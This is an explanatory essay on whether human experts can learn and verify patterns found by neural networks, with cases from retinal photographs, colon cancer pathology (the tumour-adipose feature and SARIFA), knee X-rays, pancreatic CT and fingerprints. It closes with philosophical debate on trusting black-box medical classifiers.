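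| Property | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage above the macula in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
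| More vessel coverage below the macula in men | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |
| Wider vessel-free zone in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
| More vessel coverage overall in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference found in the first set shrank when the researchers looked at more data. They had deliberately kept that set small so that only the largest effects would show up. But in a small set, only differences that look large can reach significance, and some of them look large by chance. If the researchers had stopped at the first set, ophthalmologists might now be taught that men have larger optic discs.

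The confirmation is in some respects less secure than it looks. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted the directions, but only the nodes, the branches and the darker ring would have passed two-sided tests. The paper's totals also imply that the 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients must have contributed more than one, but the tests treated every photograph as independent.

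The paper is also inconsistent about which properties went forward to the second round. Ten first-round results are below 0.05 in its table, but there are nine in the text. Those nine include vessel coverage of the macula, but the second table has coverage of the whole retina instead. Both sets came from a hospital that also supplied part of the training data, so an artefact of its cameras could have passed both rounds.

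### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one photograph from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's without getting any feedback. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly different from guessing.

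A short presentation then described the differences, such as the brighter ring around the disc in women and the more prominent vessels above the macula in men. Participants practised on 50 pairs and saw the right answer after each one. The training took about 15 minutes. On another 100 trials without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

Without a heat map or a score to help them, both groups could now do something that neither could before. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's work on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a task that professionals take years to master. Novices did as well as the professionals once the researchers pointed out a simple distinguishing feature. In both cases, the difficulty seems to lie much more in knowing where to look than in seeing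 what is there.

Nobody seems to have learned much better than anyone else. If everyone had the same skill, luck alone would give scores on 100 trials a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 4.0 points for the ophthalmologists and 3.7 for the others. This may be why a separate test of general ability to recognise unfamiliar objects did not predict how much people improved.

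Both groups scored higher during practice (74.3% for the ophthalmologists and 80.2% for the others) than afterwards. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the learning may not have lasted beyond the practice session. The practice pairs may also have been easier. The study did not test whether people could still do the task weeks later, which an ophthalmologist would need to know before relying on the skill.

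The study also lacked a group that practised with feedback but did not see the presentation. People could have learned to use some other cue from the fifty pairs with answers, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the five named differences.

### What the gap between people and networks implies

The results for people and networks are directly comparable because an AUC measures how often a network would choose the man's photograph from a pair, which was the participants' task. A score of 66% therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. Delavari and colleagues say the trained participants were on a par with their network. This is true of the network's AUC of 0.658 on the public collection, but its AUC of 0.728 on the Vancouver photographs is somewhat better.

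A network trained on far more photographs can do much better than either. Poplin and colleagues used about 1.8 million, against the Vancouver group's 3,306, and reached an AUC of 0.97. According to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Ipek Oruç, who led the Vancouver research, thinks the gap between the participants' 66% and a perfect score suggests that more differences remain to be found. That is probably right, but part of the gap may also arise because people can know about a difference and still be unable to judge it accurately by eye or combine it with others.

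Human-defined measurements help separate these two causes. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) measured vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina in 112 healthy eyes. A formula combining the measurements distinguished men from women with what the paper calls an accuracy of 77.9%. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 properties on a single dataset without correcting for the number of tests. The differences in disc shape, vessels and colour also appeared in the larger study on the island of Kumejima, which partly answers this objection.

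The Kumejima formula's figure of 80.4% is best read as an AUC of 0.804, not as the share of eyes that the formula classified correctly. Yamashita and colleagues call it an accuracy in 2026, but they write in their methods section that they quantified accuracy by the AUC. The scores for men and women are consistent with this, with averages of 0.35 and 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Two bell curves with those values would give an AUC of about 0.81 but would put only about 74% of eyes on the correct side of the midpoint. It is therefore fair to compare the figure with the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues.

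Trained people reach 0.66, a formula with 42 exact measurements reaches 0.80, and the best network reaches 0.97. The difference between people and the formula probably reflects features that people can name but cannot measure or combine by eye. The difference between the formula and the network consists of information that nobody has yet named or that the measurements capture too crudely. This division is rough because the three figures come from different populations and cameras, so either difference could be larger or smaller than it appears.

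Two groups found one of the differences in different ways. Delavari and colleagues started from a network's pictures and found that the ring around the disc was darker in men after they converted the photographs to grey. Yamashita and colleagues started from clinical knowledge and found less green in the same area in Japanese men. Green usually counts most in a conversion to grey, so the two results agree. Because the groups had different starting points, this agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

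*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the group's combined score is related to body height or eye length. Within each sex, the score was unrelated to height and only weakly correlated with eye length (−0.12 in men and −0.13 in women). These correlations account for less than 2% of the variation within each sex, so eye length is unlikely to be the main explanation for the score, even though men have slightly longer eyes and a longer eye can shift the vessels and change the colour of the retina.

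### An online quiz with a weaker result

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to the first Yamashita study in a letter with the same title. Their network predicted sex correctly for 82.9% of photographs. To find out what it used, they moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the output changed. In 80% of them, the output changed most when the square was around the optic disc. They then looked through hundreds of correctly classified photographs and noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed between the sexes.

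They also ruled out the idea that the network relies on a patchwork pattern in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Most women might have such a pattern because each of their cells switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so would lack the pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female.

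Dieck and colleagues built an online quiz around features that people could see, such as the angle between two veins on the nasal side of the disc. Users read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then judged 50 more without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, slightly but significantly better than guessing. The best reached about 70%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than other people.

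Judging single photographs is harder than choosing between two. If a viewer's impressions of men's and women's eyes follow two overlapping bell curves, someone who is right for 54% of single photographs would be right for about 56% of pairs, still well below the 66% in Vancouver. The quiz relied heavily on one cue and its users had no supervision, so the result may reflect the teaching more than the limits of human sight.

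### Recognising the tumour-adipose feature in patches

The tumour-adipose feature, which came from grouping image patches, was much easier to learn. Wulczyn and colleagues showed five people 50 example patches, let them practise on 50 more, and then showed them the clustering program's labels. The test used 200 new patches, half from the cluster, so guessing would give 50%. The two pathologists matched the program's labels on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three non-pathologists matched them on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

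All five co-wrote the paper, so they knew the feature better than most people would after a short lesson. They did not know the survival model's scores or the patients' outcomes. An answer counted as correct if it matched the program's label, which was not an independent judgement of the tissue. The percentages therefore show how well people learned to recognise the cluster, but do not measure whether it matters to patients.

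The two pathologists differed from the program on 26 and 19 of the 200 patches, but from each other on only 13 (93.5% agreement), so both must have differed from the program on the same 16 patches. Unrelated mistakes would have overlapped on only two or three. The pathologists therefore seem to have learned a shared idea of the feature that differs slightly from the cluster. Wulczyn and colleagues had not removed patches that failed to fit the written description, so the pathologists may well have been applying it more strictly than the program.

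### Scoring whole cases

In practice, a pathologist has to search entire slides for the feature, and the result has to help predict what happens to the patient. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested both requirements on 258 consecutive cases of stage II or III colon cancer from a hospital in Monza, Italy. The feature had originally been discovered in patients from Austria.

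Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience in digestive diseases studied the example patches. They then scored some archived cases from their own hospital together to agree on a standard. For the study, each worked alone with glass slides and an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded the feature in each case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread.

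The two pathologists gave the same grade in 72% of cases. When the question was only whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90%, with a kappa of 0.69. The formula for kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each pathologist uses each grade. Solving for pₑ gives

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.90 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.68

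Chance agreement is this high because the feature is not widespread in most tumours. If each pathologist had called the feature widespread in a random 20% of cases, both would have said "widespread" in 4% of cases and "not widespread" in 64%, for a total of 68%. The pathologists' actual agreement was 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

The pathologists disagreed in 28% of cases, but in only 10% did one of them call the feature widespread and the other not. In the remaining 18%, they disagreed about whether it was absent, in one place or in several.

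L'Imperio and colleagues point out that a kappa of 0.69 compares well with values for established features of the same cancer. Published values range from 0.23 to 0.28 for small-vessel invasion judged on routine slides, and from 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, where small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge. But the two pathologists had learned the feature together, and both co-wrote the study. Agreement could be lower between strangers at different hospitals, and L'Imperio and colleagues say the field still needs scoring guidelines.

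After they had settled their disagreements, the researchers compared the grades with survival. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients die at twice the rate of the comparison group at any given time. These ratios are adjusted for the stage of the cancer, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Grade and comparison group | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unifocal, against absent | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
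| Multifocal, against absent | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Multifocal or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |

The last row shows the researchers' prespecified main analysis. The association was significant for death from any cause but not for death from the cancer (p = 0.07). This is a weakness because Wulczyn and colleagues had trained the original model to predict death from the cancer. Only 36 of the 123 deaths were recorded as deaths from the cancer, so the study had little power to detect that association.

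L'Imperio and colleagues say the risk depends on the amount of the feature, but the pattern in the table looks more like a threshold. Patients with one or several areas did no worse than patients with none, and only widespread involvement raised the risk. It remained associated with both outcomes after adjustment for age, tumour grade, invasion of small vessels and other factors, although the association with death from the cancer was barely significant (hazard ratio 2.19, p = 0.047). Widespread involvement was also the category on which the pathologists agreed well.

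The results show that two trained pathologists can find the feature without a computer, and that their findings help predict survival in another country. The retinal study showed less, because its participants learned to predict a label that everyone already knew.

### Teaching with counterfactual images

Neither of these studies tested whether the kind of explanation affects how well people learn. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with photographs of birds. Its method takes photographs of two species and searches for the part of the second that would most change the network's answer if it replaced a part of the first. It then highlights both parts, such as the beaks of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant.

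The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session they used nine training photographs to learn to tell two species apart, with an example of each species on the screen. After a wrong answer, they saw the highlighted parts, a Grad-CAM heat map, or only a notice that the answer was wrong, depending on the version of the lesson. They then classified five new photographs from memory.

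Participants were right 78.8% of the time after lessons with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with neither. This order is consistent with the idea that comparing images teaches people more than showing them where to look. But Goyal and colleagues report a confidence level of 87% for the advantage over no explanation and 51% for the advantage over Grad-CAM, and researchers usually require 95%. In a smaller group of nine people without a background in machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones.

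A follow-up, *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), improved the matching so that the method more often compares a head with a head and a wing with a wing. It also blurred everything outside the highlighted part to keep participants from learning other differences between the birds. People learned better from the well-matched pairs. The researchers had chosen photographs on which their method's matches were clearly better than the older methods' matches, so the result shows that good matches help but overstates how much the new method would help on average.

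More recent work applies the idea to scientific images. A review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for peer review assisted by language models, describes DIFFusion, a method that gradually turns an image of one category into another. It was tested on images including retinas, butterflies and simulated black holes. According to the review, 30 participants learned to distinguish categories significantly better from these transitions than from still images. This account is second-hand and gives no accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence that the method would help an ophthalmologist.

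In the bird studies, ornithologists already knew the differences, and anyone could see them. People might learn an unknown pattern just as effectively from counterfactual images, but they could equally learn an artefact, because they have no way to tell whether an image exaggerates a real pattern or an artefact.

### The classifier's feature or another one

People can pass a recognition test by using a different feature from the one the classifier uses. In the Kumejima data, for example, smokers had more masculine retinas than non-smokers, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.57. Someone who had learned to tell masculine retinas from feminine ones could pick out smokers with an AUC of about 0.69. But 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women, and within each sex, smokers and non-smokers had almost the same scores. That person would be recognizing sex, while a classifier for smoking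 might be responding to tobacco damage.

The test can also be too easy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines a common format in which people see images that activate a network's feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images has the feature. People can often answer by noticing that one new image belongs with the weak examples, without knowing what the feature is. The paper proposes a control that replaces the strong examples with uninformative images. If the test measures only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%, the level of chance.

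In the Vancouver study, the link between what people learned and what the network uses is mostly untested. Delavari and colleagues showed that men and women differ in five properties, but did not change those properties in a photograph to see whether the network's output moved. The five differences may not fully explain the participants' results either. On the 400 photographs, even a person who measured all five perfectly, and for whom each one added independent information, would have an AUC of about

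Φ(√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) / √2) ≈ 0.65

The real figure must be lower, because nodes, branches and total length largely measure the same thing. Yet the participants reached 66%. The test pairs may have shown larger differences than the 400 photographs did, or people may judge the prominence of vessels better than the software measures it. The participants may instead have learned to recognize something else during practice.

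Dieck and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between people and a network. If both rely on the same feature, they should tend to find the same photographs easy. The researchers found no significant correlation between how confidently people classified the photographs correctly and how confidently the network did. This hints that they use different features, but the people were right only 54% of the time, so they were mostly guessing, which would obscure any correlation produced by a shared feature.

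A better test would compare trained experts with the network on photographs of men's eyes only. Every photograph would then have the same label, so any agreement about which eyes look more masculine would have to come from something in the pictures that both respond to. Researchers could also lighten the ring around the disc in some photographs and see whether the experts' answers and the network's scores shift together. Including a group that practises with feedback but never hears the description would show what the description adds.

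The feature an expert learns to see may differ slightly from the one the model uses, and how much this matters depends on what the expert wants to know. A pathologist who uses widespread tumour-adipose involvement to judge a patient's risk can rely on the survival data from Monza even if the original model responds to something slightly different. An ophthalmologist who has to vouch for a classifier can't rely on being able to see that men have more branching vessels, because the classifier could still get most of its accuracy from the camera.

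## Confirming a pattern by evidence other than sight

Experts can use measurements, patients' records and experiments to test a pattern they cannot see. Each kind of evidence counts against a particular rival explanation.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern predicts the label at new sites | A quirk of one hospital, machine or sample | A shortcut common to all the sites |
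| The pattern still predicts the label after adjustment for a confounder | That confounder, if researchers measured it well | A confounder that nobody measured |
| Changing the object changes the outcome | The pattern merely accompanies the cause | The change affected something else too |
| The pattern predicts later events | The network copied how experts label images | General ill health, or differences in care |
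| Other researchers find the pattern by different means | An artefact of one network or method | A confounder present in both sets of data |

Replication is often the easiest check. *Glyph*, for example, retested its associations on patients from other hospitals. Intervention is the hardest, because it means changing the cell, animal or patient and not just the picture. A biologist who thinks a texture in cell images comes from the cell's internal skeleton can dissolve the skeleton with a drug and see whether the texture disappears. Doctors can rarely do anything like this to patients, so most of the medical evidence comes from the other four checks.

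### A cancer feature found twice

Pathologists learned to score the tumour-adipose feature of colorectal cancer after a survival model had led researchers to it. A second group, Martin, Grosser and colleagues, found a very similar feature with an ordinary microscope during routine diagnosis at the University Hospital of Augsburg (*Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, 2021). They noticed that in some aggressive colon cancers, tumour cells at the growing edge lay directly against fat cells, whereas in other tumours fibrous tissue had formed between the two.

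They called these places SARIFA. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one gland, or one group of at least five tumour cells, touches fat cells with no reactive tissue in between. Two pathologists classified 449 tumours without knowing the patients' outcomes or each other's answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for patients treated up to 2011 and 0.77 for later ones. In a timed sample, classification took an average of 21 seconds per case.

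The first survival results were mixed. Among the 196 earlier patients, 26% of those with SARIFA died of colon cancer, compared with 9% of those without it. After adjustment for stage and other risk factors, the hazard ratio was 3.5, with a wide confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.1. Among the 253 later patients, those with SARIFA developed metastases and died sooner, but neither association remained significant after adjustment. Martin and colleagues suggest that the shorter follow-up may explain this.

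They had read the work of Wulczyn and colleagues by the time they published, and they commented on the similarity. But the hospital's review board had approved their study in May 2020, before the survival model's results were published. This fits their account of discovering the pattern independently, although the approval date does not show when they first noticed it.

### How far the two features overlap

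The two teams later compared their features. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, looked for SARIFA in the image patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published:

| Patches | Number | Showing SARIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the centre of the tumour-adipose cluster | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| Chosen at random from the cluster | 25 | 16 (64%) |
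| From the cluster, used for practice | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| From the cluster, used for testing | 100 | 63 (63%) |
| From outside the cluster | 125 | 0 |

SARIFA was present in 117 of the 175 tumour-adipose patches (66.9%). It appeared in all of the most typical patches but only 61% of the rest. In the patches without it, a strip of fibrous or inflamed tissue often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus from the tumour touched the fat. Some of these patches contained inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled cancer.

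None of the other 125 patches showed SARIFA, which suggests that it falls almost entirely within the machine-found tumour-adipose cluster, but 125 patches are too few to establish this. Zero out of 125 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, and the other 199 clusters cover most of the tumour tissue. If all 200 clusters were equally large, a rate of only 0.3% outside that cluster would mean as many SARIFA patches outside it as inside.

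Reitsam and colleagues then asked whether closeness to fat matters without direct contact. They used 207 colorectal cancers from a public American collection, of which 69 were SARIFA-positive. Among the other 138, they found the tumour-adipose feature in 45, and survival in these patients was not significantly shorter than in the remaining 93. The researchers take this as a sign that direct contact is what matters.

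The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because it involved few patients and was based only on whether the tumour-adipose feature was present, not on how widespread it was. Among the patients in Monza, only widespread involvement had raised the risk, so small amounts of the feature would not have predicted survival in the American patients even if direct contact made no difference.

The two features may also differ in how their amount affects risk. In *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024) report that in stomach cancer the largest difference in survival was between patients with no SARIFA and patients with a little. They describe the tumour-adipose feature as behaving in the same way, but the results from Monza do not support this. The findings would be reconciled if direct contact were more common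 in tumours where the tumour-adipose feature is widespread, which is possible, but nobody has tested this.

### Replication and the problem of tumour depth

Other groups have since confirmed that SARIFA predicts survival. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, studied 1,876 patients from two Finnish hospitals. Eight people, only three of them pathologists, classified 30 of the cases with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.80.

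At the first hospital, patients with SARIFA died of colorectal cancer at 3.56 times the rate of other patients. After adjustment for stage, grade, tumour budding and other factors, the ratio was 1.75. At the second hospital, adjustment lowered the ratio from 3.72 to 2.09. On the model's logarithmic scale, adjustment removed 56% of the association at the first hospital and 44% at the second, so about half of the association reflected factors that doctors already record.

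As with the tumour-adipose feature, depth of growth is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rest. Only three of 184 shallow (stage I) tumours at the first hospital were SARIFA-positive, and none of 187 at the second. Tapiainen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tumours that had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and the adjusted ratios were still 1.62 and 2.26. But the SARIFA-positive tumours in this group had grown further into the fat, and the model did not adjust for that distance.

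Adjusting for a rough measure can leave much of a confounder's effect in place. Suppose that a tumour's true extent completely explains why fat contact predicts death, and that extent has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. Contact and death then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the recorded stage has a correlation of 0.8 with true extent, its correlation with both contact and death is 0.56. After adjustment for stage, the correlation between contact and death is

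(0.49 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.26

Contact would still seem to carry information of its own, although in this example it carries none beyond true extent.

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined the published results. Across seven groups with 5,932 patients, the adjusted hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 1.77 (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, it was 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68) across five groups. The results agreed closely across groups, so they are unlikely to be explained by a quirk of one hospital. However, all the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to test whether researchers had left negative results unpublished. Two of the paper's four authors belong to the Augsburg group that first described SARIFA.

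The finding has not yet been confirmed in every cancer. Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026), in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, found only one study of SARIFA in prostate cancer, with 301 patients. Its hazard ratio for death was 1.29, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 2.20, so the result is compatible with no difference in risk.

### Why touching fat might matter

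The Augsburg group's main hypothesis is that tumour cells take up fatty acids from neighbouring fat cells and use them as fuel. In the American tumours, Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in transporting fatty acids, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active when the tumour-adipose feature was present. Several other genes linked to fat metabolism were more active in SARIFA-positive tumours than in tumours with only the tumour-adipose feature.

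Some of this may simply be because samples in which tumour touches fat contain more fat. The researchers measured gene activity in whole pieces of tissue, and one of the genes, *ADIPOQ*, is characteristic of fat cells. Studies that measure the tumour cells separately are more convincing. According to Märkl and colleagues, such studies found raised *FABP4* activity within the tumour in stomach cancer. In prostate cancer, Mikhaleva and colleagues report more CD36 protein in tumour cells at the growing edge of SARIFA-positive tumours, but no difference in FABP4.

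A weakened immune response could also be involved. Tapiainen and colleagues found fewer T cells in SARIFA-positive tumours and more macrophages of a type that tends to help tumours grow. The weaker response might allow the tumour to reach the fat, or contact with fat might weaken the response. Obesity, which Wulczyn and colleagues had suggested as a possible reason, now looks unlikely because Märkl and colleagues found no association between SARIFA and body mass index.

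An intervention would be the best test of the fuel hypothesis. The 2026 meta-analysis cites preclinical experiments on ovarian cancer in which blocking FABP4 reduced the amount of tumour. Similar experiments on SARIFA-positive bowel tumours could show whether contact with fat contributes to the poor outcome or only accompanies it.

The pathologists in Augsburg found the association between fat contact and survival without using a network, so it cannot be an artefact of the survival model or the clustering. Märkl and colleagues add that two other deep-learning studies also highlighted fat cells close to the tumour. However, a network and a pathologist can both respond to the same confounder, such as tumour depth, which is present in everyone's slides.

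### Knee pain that standard grades miss

Nobody has been able to name the pattern in the next case. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for osteoarthritis. Some doctors have concluded that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether something inside the knee that the grades don't measure could explain it.

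One network was trained on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people to predict how much pain they reported. Because it learned from patients' reports, it could find signs that radiologists do not grade, whereas a network trained on radiologists' grades can at best reproduce those grades. On 1,295 other patients, its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

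Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network. The standard grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

The researchers checked several rival explanations. They found that the network still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and found no evidence that it relied on body mass index, image artefacts or one recruitment site. Standard radiological features explained only 73% of the variation in its scores. Among patients who started with equal pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

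The check within racial groups shows that the score contains more than a patient's race. The score may still contain some information about race, though, which could let the network account for part of the gap without having found anything in the knee. When the researchers trained a network without any Black patients, it could not learn that Black patients report more pain, but it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. Diverse training data may have shown these networks more kinds of knee damage, or it may have allowed them to use race.

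The same collection of X-rays also contains shortcuts. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling used knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, confirms that the images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which Pierson and colleagues had also used. Both teams used the same standard network design, ResNet-18. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

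A person's knee doesn't show what they drink, so the beer classifier probably relied on differences between clinics, machines or groups of patients. The pain network could have used the same differences. Pierson and colleagues tested for some of these differences, and the prediction of later pain is better evidence than accuracy alone. But their test patients came from the same study as their training patients, and they say the result needs confirmation in other populations.

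Researchers could not work out which features of the knee the network used. A specialist quoted in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* suspects that the network detects hardening of the bone just beneath the cartilage. Researchers could measure this hardening on the X-rays and see whether it predicts both the network's score and the patient's pain.

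### Pancreatic cancer on scans read as normal

Later outcomes are especially useful when a disease becomes visible only after the image was taken. Pancreatic cancer usually causes no clear symptoms until it has spread, but some patients had an abdominal CT scan for another reason months or years earlier. Researchers can re-examine the scans in which radiologists found nothing, knowing which patients later developed cancer.

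In 2022, Sovanlal Mukherjee, Ajit Goenka and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained classifiers to distinguish scans of 155 patients, taken between three months and three years before they were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, from scans of 265 people who had stayed free of the disease. The classifiers used measures of texture within the pancreas. The best one had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for radiologists who looked at the same scans.

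The group's 2026 study in the journal *Gut* tested a newer system, REDMOD, on a more realistic mix of scans with far fewer cancers. REDMOD detected about 73% of the cancers, a median of about 16 months before diagnosis, while radiologists who reread the scans detected about 39%. Specialists looking for cancer could therefore see some of the signs, but apparently not all of them.

A later diagnosis of cancer is a stronger label than a radiologist's opinion, because it does not depend on what anyone saw in the first scan. A classifier trained on it could still learn a shortcut, because people who will develop pancreatic cancer may be scanned at different hospitals, for different symptoms or with different settings from people who will not. CT settings can alter texture inside the pancreas as well as outside it.

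Even a genuine pattern can be of little use for screening. If 50 of 10,000 people have a hidden cancer, and a classifier detects 73% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, it will flag about 37 people with cancer and 995 without. To find out whether acting on these flags helps patients, researchers would have to follow people forward from the scan, with a plan for what doctors do when someone is flagged.

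### Fingerprints from different fingers

In the 2024 paper *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, Gabe Guo, Hod Lipson and colleagues challenged examiners' long-standing practice of treating prints from two fingers of one person as if they had nothing useful in common. They trained a network on pairs of prints, some from different fingers of one person and some from different people. It learned to give prints from the same person similar embeddings. On a single new pair, it could tell whether both prints came from the same person with about 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

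A person's prints might instead look similar because people usually give them all in one session, on the same scanner and with equally dry or damp skin. To find out what the network used, the researchers gave it simplified versions of the prints. It did almost as well with only the ridge directions, particularly near the centre of the print. It did much worse with only the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, which examiners normally compare. A map of ridge directions contains little information about ink or moisture, so this is good evidence that the similarity is in the fingers themselves.

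Forensic specialists objected more to the researchers' claims about the result than to the result itself. Christophe Champod of the University of Lausanne said that the field had known about similarities between a person's fingers since the nineteenth century. For example, a person with a whorl on one finger is more likely to have whorls on others. Simon Cole, who studies the history of fingerprinting, pointed out that two prints can be similar without being identical, so the finding does not undermine the belief that each print is unique. He also doubted that the finding had much practical value, since police usually record all ten fingers.

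Sarah Fieldhouse of Staffordshire University asked whether the similarity would persist when prints are twisted and smeared at a crime scene. The networks had learned from deliberately recorded prints, so replicating the result on more prints of that kind would not answer her question. The evidence supports a statistical association between fingers, but it does not justify telling a court that two different fingers belong to the same person, because an accuracy of 77% on balanced pairs means the network is wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

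### Whether acceptance requires understanding

If a classifier passes enough of these checks, an expert may have good reason to rely on it without knowing what it responds to. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about whether such checks are enough.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine already accepts treatments on evidence that they work, even when no one can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. Plausible theories of disease have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be harmful. London concludes that developers should show that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular task, and that also requiring an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system.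 He does not think accurate predictions reveal causes, so doctors should not choose treatments to target the features behind them.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the weaknesses of explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that a heat map leaves the doctor to guess which property of the highlighted area mattered, and people tend to guess something that makes sense to them. The explanation is also an approximation with errors of its own. A doctor therefore cannot use it to decide whether to trust a prediction for a particular patient. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation in many settings instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers audit a system for faults.

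In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a general theory of why such trust is justified. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results, even if the person cannot follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, stable results under varied conditions, expert knowledge and a history of success. They add that transparency would only move the problem, because anyone who uses a second program to explain the first needs a reason to trust the second. They do not think reliability settles whether a doctor should act on a result, because that also depends on the patient's interests and values.

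The most serious objection to all three arguments is that validation data can contain the same shortcut as the training data. The beer classifier would look moderately reliable on any number of held-out patients from the same study. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that some shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers also worked at other hospitals. A classifier's past success is evidence about the conditions in which it was tested, and the classifier may fail when a hospital buys a new scanner.

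The comparison with drugs has the same weakness. A drug trial assigns patients to treatment at random, which breaks the link between the treatment and everything else about the patient. Testing a classifier on stored images does not do this. A trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the classifier, but this would show only whether using it helps patients in those hospitals, not whether the pattern comes from the body or from the machine.

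Defenders of validation can reply that this calls for better tests rather than an understanding of the classifier. Researchers can collect images in which the equipment and the selection of patients no longer predict the label, and keep monitoring the classifier after hospitals adopt it. These measures answer much of the objection, but someone has to suspect a shortcut before designing data to exclude it. Even an imperfect explanation can raise that suspicion, for example when a heat map highlights a text marker. A doctor may not need to understand the classifier to use it, but the people who validate it benefit from knowing as much as possible about what it responds to.

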